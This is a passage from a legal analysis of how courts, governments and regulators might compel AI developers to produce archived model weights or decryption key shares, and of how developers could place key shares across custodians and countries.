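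The usual solution is to ask the Swiss authorities for help. Under a 1973 treaty, American prosecutors can request it in criminal cases, though compulsory measures normally require that the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland. A Swiss prosecutor could then order the custodian, as a holder of evidence, to hand over the key. She could not refuse on the ground that she is not a suspect, and Article 271 would no longer prevent her from complying. Civil litigants would have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, which is likely to be slower and to allow only narrow requests.

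## Demands for AI models and their weights, 2023–2026

No court or government seems to have publicly ordered an AI developer to hand over the weights of an archived frontier model, or the keys to them. There could be secret orders, such as UK technical capability notices. In public disputes, litigants have mostly wanted training data, source code and users' conversations. Among governments, the US probably came closest in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. Any conclusion about archived weights drawn from these disputes is an inference.

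### Relevance and proportionality

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand documents, data and physical objects from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers how much is at stake, how important the material is, and whether its likely benefit outweighs the burden of producing it.

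On 22 January 2026, in *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied a request by Elon Musk's companies X and xAI for OpenAI's source code. The companies had sued Apple and OpenAI over an agreement that made ChatGPT the only AI chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system. They wanted to use the code to show that Apple could have built in xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well.

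OpenAI had already produced technical information about the interfaces that connect other software to its models. It had also offered to agree either that neither side would rely on source code as evidence or that nobody would argue that the code made integration infeasible. X and xAI accepted neither compromise. The magistrate judge held that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He added that even if the code were relevant, a litigant who wants such sensitive information must first try to prove its case without it.

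A developer could use the same reasoning against a demand for weights, which are at least as sensitive as source code. It is less persuasive if the plaintiff is a user who claims that a retired model encouraged him to harm himself, because the model's behaviour would be the main issue and the user is not a competitor. He would still have to explain why a supervised run of the model was not enough.

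A group of authors, including Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. They too failed to get more source code, but for a procedural reason. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they had not identified any earlier request covering the code, so it did not decide whether a model's code is relevant in a copyright case. According to Meta, the plaintiffs first asked for the code on 9 October 2024 and complained to the judge on the day Meta's response was due.

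The same order shows how literally a judge may read a request. The authors had asked for Llama's training data and also wanted information about other copies of the same books at Meta. The judge refused to require it because their request covered only data that Meta used to develop the models. A litigant who asked for "the model" might face a similar dispute over whether the request covered an old version or the key needed to read it.

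Disney and other studios sued Midjourney, which makes an image and video generator, for copying their characters. Midjourney demanded documents about the studios' own use of AI to support its fair use defence. In June 2026, a California court ordered the studios to produce documents sufficient to show how they had developed any consumer image or video generator that featured the characters. According to Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the order gave "training datasets, datasources, or model weights" as examples.

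A studio could perhaps comply by describing its weights, since it has to produce only enough to show how it developed the generator. But the order makes it hard for a developer to argue that weights are never discoverable. The court did exclude AI tools that the studios did not intend for consumers, so a developer with archived weights might argue that an experimental model it never released is similarly irrelevant to a dispute about a public product.

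### Protective orders and supervised inspection

A judge who considers sensitive material relevant can still restrict who sees it. Protective orders often allow only outside lawyers and approved experts to see trade secrets. They commonly require the other side to read source code on a secured computer with no internet connection and to print only short extracts.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for training data in 2024. Lawyers for authors who were suing the company could inspect the data on a secured computer at its San Francisco office. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a complete GPT-4 training dataset to the authors' lawyers.

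In a lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster wanted more of the web content that Perplexity's system draws on and more of its log data. The court found all of it relevant but thought full production disproportionate, according to ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*. Perplexity had to hand over one more snapshot of the content and host six more months of log data for inspection.

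Volume alone is a poor objection to a demand for records. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, and in January 2026 a judge in New York upheld an order to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records of its models' output. These records predate a filter that stops OpenAI's models from repeating protected text.

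Courts could make the log orders less intrusive by taking a sample and removing names. Neither works for weights, because a tenth of a model's numbers would not answer questions as the model did. The court would have to control access to the whole model instead. For the example archive, an inspection might go as follows:

1. The company combines three key shares, decrypts the one model at issue and loads it onto an isolated machine with enough computing power to run it.
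2. Experts for both sides check the files' hash values against the archive's inventory, to confirm that this is the right model and nobody has altered it.
3. The plaintiff's expert enters prompts and records the answers. The company's staff can watch for attempts to copy the weights.
4. The company erases the readable copy once the court no longer needs it. The encrypted original stays in the archive.

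The expert may not want the company to see every prompt, since failed tests could reveal the plaintiff's strategy. The Midjourney ruling supports her, because the court did not make the studios disclose prompts that had produced nothing for their complaint. A court could order that the machine record the prompts in a file that only the plaintiff can open.

Plaintiffs also take a risk when they inspect material on a machine the defendant controls. In November 2024 the *New York Times* told a court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results that the newspaper's experts had collected on a machine OpenAI provided. The judge could appoint a neutral expert to run the inspection instead, but the developer would then have to trust that expert's security.

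### When the weights themselves are the evidence

A plaintiff can usually learn how a model behaves by running it. But some disputes are about the weights themselves, which gives a litigant a much better reason to demand them.

In a theft case, for example, a developer might accuse a rival of copying its retired model. An exact copy would have the same hash values as the original, so the parties would not have to exchange weights. If the rival had trained its copy further, even slightly, the hash values would no longer match, and an expert would have to compare the weights directly. A lightly altered copy would closely match the original, number by number, which would not normally happen if the two models had started from different random numbers.

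Copyright disputes can also lead to demands for access to a model. A filter may stop a model from reciting a book it has memorised. An expert with access beneath the filter can test for memorisation by giving the model the opening of a passage and measuring the probability it assigns to each next word. This doesn't require taking a copy of the weights, but an ordinary user account may not be enough.

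Courts disagree about whether weights can themselves be an illegal copy. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected that claim against Stability AI because the company's image model did not store the photographs used to train it. In July 2026 a Munich court treated a music generator's weights as open to a copyright claim in their own right in *GEMA v. Suno*, though that ruling is not final. A developer can hardly argue that the weights are irrelevant when they are the alleged copy, but it could still ask for them to be compared with the copyrighted works on its own premises.

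### Keeping a retired model and its key for a lawsuit

A US company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information, such as model weights, that it should have kept and cannot restore or replace. A court would probably treat an encrypted model as lost if the company destroyed the last usable key, but no court seems to have decided this for an AI model.

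If the loss of evidence harmed the other side, a judge can order whatever is necessary to make up for the harm. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or rule against the company outright. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

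Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes a May 2025 order in the *New York Times* copyright case that required OpenAI to keep output logs it would normally have deleted. By analogy, a court could order a developer to suspend the deletion of a retired model and keep enough key shares to decrypt it.

The developer's reasons for a deletion may become evidence too. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data obtained from LibGen, a pirate library of books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the judge thought the messages could help show wilful infringement. A developer that destroys a model for safety reasons would benefit from recording those reasons at the time.

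A duty to preserve evidence would change little for models that Anthropic has already promised to keep, but it could matter more for the experimental models outside that promise. In the example archive, the company would have to make sure at least three share holders kept their shares, which might mean sending instructions to its law firm and asking its former engineer to cooperate. The company could still replace an old wrapping key if it first checked that the new one worked.

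The *New York Times* has asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. A plaintiff could therefore insist that a developer preserve a model until trial, then ask the judge to order its deletion.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, the government can put its orders ahead of other customers', require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Wilfully refusing an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

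Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the government demands. The paper does not analyse a demand for weights, so the last row of the table is an inference.

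| Demand | Case for the government | Case for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the existing service | The power to jump the queue is well established, and agencies regularly use it for software and IT services | A company can normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms |
| The same model on changed terms | The model is the same product, and the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary | The limits are part of the service, and the company offers nobody a version without them |
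| A retrained model | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand |
| The weights | The weights already exist, and the Act covers materials as well as services | A developer that sells only access does not supply weights to anyone |

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on the question of changed terms. But he cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who says the government has barely used this power since the Korean War. Baker also argues that if Congress wanted to make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally supply, it should have said so clearly. Some federal agencies have read the law more broadly.

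The demand for retraining is legally weaker. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempt to make Apple write new software, though the government would have a stronger case than it did against Apple because the Defense Production Act expressly gives it power to compel. The Supreme Court is also sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous laws, as it was when it struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

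A demand for weights falls somewhere between changed terms and retraining. The Act defines materials to include products and the technical information needed to use them, so the government could argue that the weights are a product and the key is technical information. The developer could cite a regulation that normally lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", though the Commerce Department can override it. The developer's argument still seems better, because a customer who buys access to a service has not bought the means to run it without the supplier.

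A developer that no longer offers a retired model to anyone could also argue that even an order for access would require a service it has stopped providing. The Pentagon would probably need a retired model only if it had built a system around one.

The government might have a stronger motive to demand weights than to demand access. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A copy of the weights would remove much of that uncertainty, because the military could run the model even if the supplier objected.

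Title VII of the Defense Production Act is less coercive and lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and what measures protected them. The order did not require anyone to hand over weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Investigators could use a similar report on a modern archive to identify which custodians to approach.

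### What happened to the threat and to the Act

The government did not carry out its threat. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to call a company both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel its help.

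Anthropic challenged the decision under two statutes in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's good-faith enforcement of its contract. She also found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, whatever their motive. It adds that the majority thought Anthropic did so by training restrictions into Claude.

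On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

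Neither ruling decided what the Defense Production Act allows, but Anthropic could use the Washington majority's reasoning to oppose a demand for retraining. If restrictions that come from training are part of Claude's design, a Claude without them looks like a different product.

The case also shows that a court may refuse emergency relief. Rozenshtein expected a company that received an order under the Act to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. When Anthropic sought emergency relief from its designation, the Washington court gave it a faster hearing but left the designation in force. The court referred to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer facing an order for weights could argue that its harm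 would be permanent, because a court cannot undo what officials have learned about a model or guarantee that they have destroyed every copy.

Congress appears to have extended the Act by only ten weeks, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The new date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August. The Congressional Record (2026) lists a division with the same title in the stopgap funding bill that the House considered on 1 September and Trump signed the next day. In late November Congress had not yet agreed on another stopgap law, though CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described one as seemingly inevitable.

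If the Act lapsed, the government would lose the Title I powers that Hegseth probably had in mind. A few sections do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them shields people from liability for obeying an order under the Act, and it might protect a law firm that broke its contract with a developer by surrendering a key share.

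Some members of Congress want a longer renewal of the Defense Production Act. Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would extend it to 2031. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a separate bill that would revise how the government uses the Act.

### The European Commission's access to models

The EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to examine a developer's model. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, and it can use outside experts in either case.

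To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send a model questions and receive its answers. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes them, especially since the Act names source code. The developer could reply that the Article lists ways to access a model for testing, and that a test on the developer's own machines gives the Commission what it needs. The developer's reading seems stronger if the Commission wants a copy of the weights to leave the developer's premises. It is less convincing if the Commission's experts need to examine the weights under supervision,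 for example to look for hidden behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal.

The Commission gained power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and was due to make its first requests that month. No request for a retired model's weights is publicly known. A retired model on an offline drive poses little immediate systemic risk, so a suspected breach of the rules while the model was on the market would give the Commission a better reason to examine it.

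If the Commission requested API access to an archived model, the developer would have to decrypt and run it, but the Commission would not need a key or a readable copy. These powers apply to the model's provider, so they would not let the Commission order an outside law firm to hand over its key share.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, tangible things, written answers and testimony. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a long demand about how the company trained its models and handled false statements about people. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign that the FTC has asked for model weights.

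A company can ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, and the FTC must go to court to enforce one. Courts usually enforce an agency's demand if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably relevant and not too burdensome. If the FTC suspected a developer of lying about what its model could do, it could fairly argue that the model's weights are relevant. The developer would again do best to offer a supervised test.

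In several settlements since 2021, the FTC has also required companies to delete models and algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models makes an exception for such legal requirements.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony for any inquiry with a valid legislative purpose. No committee seems to have publicly subpoenaed a developer's weights. If one did, courts would not normally block the subpoena in advance, so the developer would have to negotiate, or refuse and risk prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in jail.

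Congress also protects confidential material less dependably than a court does. A committee can agree to keep material secret, but the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they reveal in official proceedings. That seems a good reason to offer a committee a demonstration instead of a file, and few legislative questions would require more than a demonstration.

### Objections a company could raise

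Under the collective-entity rule, a company cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, so it has to rely on other objections. How well they work depends mainly on whether the government wants a model as evidence or wants to use it.

American law does not let a company withhold evidence simply because it is a trade secret. A judge can refuse to order disclosure or attach conditions, and normally asks whether the other side's need outweighs the harm. A trade-secret objection therefore tends to affect how the evidence is disclosed. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives. These rules deter officials from leaking secrets, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an official's computer.

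A developer that objects to the burden of decrypting a model has to argue from security, because decrypting one model takes little work. Judge Orenstein considered more than the work involved when he ruled for Apple in Brooklyn, and a civil court could similarly treat the risk of theft as part of the burden. That risk is harder to dismiss if the developer can show that it guards its own copies more strictly than the recipient would. The developer's position is weaker in a criminal investigation, because under the Supreme Court's *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), courts presume that a grand jury subpoena is reasonable. A company that objects to relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation.

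The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, but this rule would offer little protection against a demand for evidence. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that people owe the public a duty to give evidence, so requiring them to do so is not a taking of their property.

The objection is much stronger if the government wants the weights to run the model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property and that the government can take it by using or disclosing it. But it held that the company's remedy was compensation, not an order to stop. A developer could therefore demand a very large sum for its weights and still have to deliver them. A court could block the delivery if no law authorised the demand, as the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's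 seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952.

Free speech is a better objection to an order to retrain a model than to an order to produce one, because giving a court an existing model does not change it or make the company endorse anything. If a developer's training choices are a form of expression, an order to remove a model's refusals could force the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein calls this issue unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection went.

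A company may have a better chance of resisting a demand if it can show that the demand is punishment for its opinions. The California judge concluded that Anthropic's designation was such a punishment, partly because officials had attacked the company's "arrogance" and had kept negotiating for its technology while calling it a threat. There would rarely be such evidence behind an ordinary plaintiff's request or a routine grand jury subpoena.

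## Choosing custodians and countries for the keys

A developer may want its archive to stay readable for decades without letting any one government open it. Splitting the key among several countries can achieve this if no country can obtain enough shares to unlock the archive. In the example archive, any three of five shares unlock all twenty models, so no country should be able to obtain more than two. It is unclear how a judge would treat a developer whose own arrangements prevent it from obeying a court order. No court seems to have considered this for AI model weights, and the nearest cases concern offshore trusts and bitcoin.

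### How many shares one country should reach

Let n be the number of shares, t the threshold, and m the largest number of shares that any one country can reach. A sound layout meets two conditions:

1. No country can unlock the archive alone. This requires m to be below the threshold, so m ≤ t − 1.
2. The archive still opens if one country's shares are lost, for example because its government seizes the tokens or forbids custodians to use them. The remaining n − m shares must meet the threshold, so m ≤ n − t.

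With five shares and a threshold of three, both conditions limit each country to two shares. Any other threshold lowers that limit. If the threshold were four, losing two shares would make the archive permanently inaccessible. If it were two, a country with two shares could open the archive alone. In either case, no country could safely hold more than one share.

Three countries are enough for five shares to meet both conditions, with two shares in each of two countries and one in the third. But any two of those governments could open the archive together. With one share in each of five countries, three governments would have to cooperate.

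A map of where the tokens are can be misleading, because courts give orders to people and companies. A developer could count like this:

1. For each share, list every country whose courts could order someone to produce it. That includes the country where the custodian lives, the country where her employer is based, and the home country of anyone with a right to recall the share.
2. Add up the shares for each country. One share may count against several countries.
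3. Do the same for losses. List each event that could destroy or freeze shares, such as the failure of a company, and check that none would affect more than two.

The table applies this count to three layouts for a US developer. Two of the layouts use five countries, including the United States.

| Layout | Shares a US court can reach | Shares left if those in the US are lost | Shares left if the developer closes |
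|---|---|---|---|
| Three shares in the US and two elsewhere, with independent holders | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| One share in each of five countries, with independent holders | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| One share in each of five countries, all held by the developer's employees | 5 | 4 | Possibly none |

Putting three shares in the United States fails both conditions. A US court could order the three holders there to unlock the archive, and if their shares were lost, the two shares abroad would not be enough to unlock it.

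Five independent holders in five countries meet both conditions. If all five work for the developer, a US court needs only one order to the company, because under the US control test a token in an employee's desk in Tokyo counts much like one in the company's own safe. An employee abroad might refuse because her country's law forbids her to comply, but the company needs only three of the five tokens. The four foreign offices therefore add little protection against a US order, and four more governments have an employee they can approach.

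These holders count as independent only if their contracts let them refuse to return the shares. A developer that agrees to this can no longer open its own archive at will.

As a compromise, the developer can keep two shares and place one with an independent custodian in each of three other countries. The developer then needs only one custodian's agreement to read a model, and the three custodians can open the archive together if the developer disappears. A US court could still obtain only two shares, as long as each custodian is free to refuse.

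### What splitting the key does to the odds

Suppose that each of the five shares has a 10% chance of being compelled at some point, and that what happens to one share does not affect the others. There are ten ways to pick three shares from five and five ways to pick four, so the chance that a government or litigant obtains at least three is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. A single unsplit key would have a 10% chance.

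The same calculation applies to lost shares. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost, three or more are lost in about 0.9% of cases, so the archive stays readable in about 99.1%. The 0.9% matches the figure for compelled disclosure because it takes three shares either to open this archive or, if they are lost, to make it unreadable.

The 10% is an assumption chosen to show the effect of splitting, and nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. If 10% were the annual risk instead of the total, each share would have about a 96% chance of being compelled at least once in thirty years. Replacing the wrapping key and all its shares each year would stop disclosures from different years from adding up, but there would still be about a 23% chance that three shares were compelled in the same year at some point in those thirty years.

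Independence between custodians is the weaker assumption. It fails when one company employs them all. If there is a 10% chance that a US court orders that company to unlock the archive, the risk of compelled disclosure is at least 10%, no matter how many countries its staff live in.

Independent custodians can also receive orders for the same reason. If a stolen copy of a retired model caused harm in several countries, investigators in each would want to examine the original and could coordinate their requests through mutual assistance treaties. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a joint effort obtains at least three shares, and that the 10% risks otherwise remain independent. The total risk is then about 2.8%, more than three times the original figure.

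Several losses can also have the same cause. Five tokens of the same model may share a defect, and five custodians paid by one company may all stop work if the company fails. A developer can reduce these risks by using different hardware and setting aside money to pay the custodians.

Ensuring that governments act independently is harder. Placing custodians in countries that rarely help one another would make joint requests less likely, but some of these countries give their own authorities broad powers over custodians with little judicial control. US export rules also discourage storing encrypted weights in several of them.

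### When a developer has arranged its own inability to comply

A developer with five independent custodians might defend itself against a contempt charge by saying that it asked them for their key shares and they refused. American courts have seldom accepted similar explanations from people who put money in foreign trusts.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999). Denyse and Michael Anderson had sold investments that turned out to be part of a Ponzi scheme. They kept their commissions in a Cook Islands trust they had created in 1995, about two years before they joined the scheme. Under the trust's terms, a court order threatening the money was an "event of duress" that removed the Andersons as trustees and left a foreign company in charge.

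In 1998 a judge ordered the Andersons to bring the money back. They faxed the foreign trustee an instruction to return it, and the trustee declared an event of duress and refused. The judge jailed them in June and released them in December, though he found them still in contempt.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons still controlled the trust. They were its "protectors" and could certify conclusively that no event of duress had occurred. They had also obtained more than $1 million from it to pay taxes. When the FTC told the court that they were protectors, they immediately tried to resign.

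The judges doubted that inability to comply would have been a defence even if the Andersons had proved it, since the trust was designed to produce the refusal, but they left that question open. They also warned that people with such trusts face an "especially high" burden of proof, because an attempt to comply may be a charade.

The Eleventh Circuit answered the question three years later in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002). Lawrence had put about $7 million in an offshore trust two months before he lost a $20.4 million arbitration. He later went bankrupt, and a judge ordered him to hand over the trust's assets. When he did not, the judge fined him $10,000 a day and jailed him.

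The Eleventh Circuit found that Lawrence still controlled the trust, because he could appoint trustees who could make him a beneficiary again. It added that his defence would fail even if he could not comply, because he had created the problem himself. Lawrence replied that he had set up the trust before the court case began, but the court rejected this argument because he had done it to protect the money from an award he expected to be made against him.

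The court also told the bankruptcy judge to review Lawrence's detention at reasonable intervals, because jail for civil contempt must end once it can no longer get the person to comply. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a judge released him on that ground in December 2006, after more than six years.

A foreign custodian's genuine refusal can still help someone avoid being held in contempt. In *United States v. Grant* (2013), Arline Grant owed more than $36 million in tax and had two offshore trusts. In 2008 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida declined to hold her in contempt because she had made significant efforts to retrieve the money and failed. The court held her in contempt in 2013, after learning that the trusts had since sent more than $221,000 to her children's accounts.

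The court then ordered Grant to ask the trustees for income every quarter and forbade her to tell them that she was acting under an order. If a custody agreement lets custodians refuse any request that the developer makes under legal compulsion, a US judge could similarly order the developer to make the request without saying why. The developer might have a better objection if the agreement required it to certify that the request was voluntary, because obeying the order would then require it to lie. The judge in Grant's case stressed that the order did not require Grant to make any false statements. But a certification clause closely resembles the duress clauses that counted against the Andersons and Lawrence.

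The law on foreign trusts is still developing. Pinner (2026) reports in *Feds Can't Repatriate Trusts In $28M Tax Suit, Court Told* that a Florida taxpayer argued in March that a US court could not make him retrieve assets from trusts governed by Bahamian law.

### A missing key share in the bitcoin case

One litigant has said that he could not comply with a court order because he lacked a share of a decryption key. In *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, David Kleiman's family claimed part of the bitcoin that Craig Wright had mined. The court ordered Wright to list his holdings as of the end of 2013. He said the information was in an encrypted file whose key he had split with Shamir's method. He had seven of the eight pieces he needed, and the only person he knew of who could say who controlled the pieces was Kleiman, who had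 died. Wright hoped that a courier would bring the last piece in January 2020. According to a filing quoted in The Block's *Court orders Craig Wright to provide a list of trustees*, he had "purposely set up" the system so that he could not open the file alone.

A magistrate judge did not believe Wright. A district judge agreed and upheld an order that he pay the other side's legal fees for the dispute. She added that his defence would have failed even if she had believed him, because he had not made all reasonable efforts to comply. He had not even looked at the encrypted file. He had also objected to the requests on other grounds for almost a year before telling the court that he could not comply.

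A developer with a real archive should find it easier to prove that its key is split, because it would have contracts, a register of shares and a working system. It should tell the court about the split in its first response, ask every custodian for help and keep their replies. The magistrate judge also ordered Wright to sign any papers needed to release a trustee's records, and a court could order a developer to sign whatever its custodians require.

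The district judge cancelled harsher sanctions that would have treated Wright and Kleiman as partners, because those sanctions were not closely enough related to the missing list. That limit might not protect a developer that could not produce a retired model in a lawsuit about what the model told a user. A judge could treat the user's account of the model's behaviour as proven, since that sanction would relate directly to the missing evidence.

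### How the trust cases apply to an archive

An archive differs from an asset-protection trust in ways that should help the developer. Spreading key shares protects against theft, natural disasters and the developer's own failure, rather than hiding money from creditors. The developer may also have chosen its custodians long before anyone thought of suing, although the Andersons' case suggests that early planning is not enough.

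The first condition on the number of shares is harder to defend because it is meant to stop any single state, including the developer's home state, from opening the archive. If planning documents said that the aim was to keep models away from American judges, the developer would look much like Lawrence. Its position would be better if the documents described a fear of corrupt officials or foreign seizure and provided a practical way to answer lawful orders.

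In the Eleventh Circuit, a developer that had deliberately made itself unable to comply would probably have no defence. In California the question is still open, but the developer would have to overcome a good deal of suspicion. Anyone who keeps a hidden way to recover the shares, as the Andersons did with their trust, should expect to lose in either place.

Sanctioning an owner does not necessarily recover assets held abroad. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* says that the Cook Islands trustee handed over $1.2 million in December 2002 to end a separate FTC lawsuit, while a judgment of more than $26 million against the Andersons remains unsettled. A determined developer might similarly keep its weights out of a court's reach, though it would face heavy fines and its executives might be jailed.

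### The case for access, and the risk to custodians

Someone harmed by a model may have no way to show how it behaved except through its archived weights. The developer may need an old model to prove that an accusation is false, and regulators might want to check whether a new model's flaw was already present in its predecessor. If the keys are placed so that no single state can open the archive, people who never agreed to that arrangement bear the consequences of the developer's security. One can also object in principle that a company choosing which courts may see its evidence is claiming a freedom that ordinary litigants do not have.

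A guardian that took over the models after their developer closed would want the keys to be recoverable, because it could do little with the encrypted files if three custodians had died or refused to help. Any right to refuse that protects an archive from a bad government also increases the risk that no one will be able to decrypt it.

The main reply is that these archives may last longer than the good behaviour of any particular government, and a court cannot recall a model once it has been copied. These risks justify a second check before an archive opens, but they do not seem to justify making lawful access impossible. A custodian could agree to help with a court order for one named model once an independent reviewer, or a court in her own country, had confirmed that the order was genuine and that a supervised test would not be enough. A judge would probably accept a few weeks' delay more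 readily than a permanent refusal, though this is untested.

Splitting the key also spreads legal risk to people who may have little to gain. A custodian who refuses an order in her own country can face prison. Custodians will not all face the same pressure, because if the authorities already have two shares, whoever holds another one decides whether the archive opens. Thieves or kidnappers may also target a custodian. If she travels to the United States, someone could serve her with a subpoena there.

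Institutions are usually better custodians than individuals because they can afford lawyers and can keep holding a key after any one person dies. But they may be easier to find, and they are less likely to risk their business for somebody else's model.

### Export controls on weights and key shares

A US developer that sends a share abroad must also consider export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to other countries, or to give technology to a foreign person inside the United States.

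Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing encrypted software or technology abroad is not an export if it meets several conditions. The material must be unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption that meets an approved or equally effective standard. The owner must not intentionally store it in a Group D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes Group D:5 as countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

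Splitting a key among outside custodians could put the exemption at risk, because the definition of end-to-end encryption bars the owner from providing "the means of decryption" to any third party. A single outside custodian probably does not have the means, since one share cannot decrypt anything, but five independent custodians together do. BIS could argue that a developer that gave away all five shares no longer qualified for the exemption. Employees are less obviously third parties, so giving them the shares may fit the exemption best, although it protects least against a US court. The developer could avoid the problem by keeping the ciphertext in the United States and sending only shares abroad, but a disaster in the United States could then destroy the only copy of the weights.

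A separate rule covers "access information", the regulations' term for data such as passwords and decryption keys that let someone read encrypted technology or software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information* requires authorisation to pass it on if the underlying material would need a licence and the sender knows that the transfer would result in an unlicensed release. BIS's *Release* applies the same licensing requirement to anyone who causes a release by using access information.

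For one share of the wrapping key, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer checks whether any control covers the weights. If none does, the access-information rule does not require a licence for the share.
2. If a control does apply, the developer asks whether sending this share would let someone read the weights without the necessary licence. One share sent to one custodian would not. Sending three to the same foreign organisation, with access to the ciphertext, very well might.
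3. The developer also plans where to combine the shares. If foreign custodians send theirs to a machine in the United States and never see the decrypted weights, there is a good argument that nobody has released anything to them.

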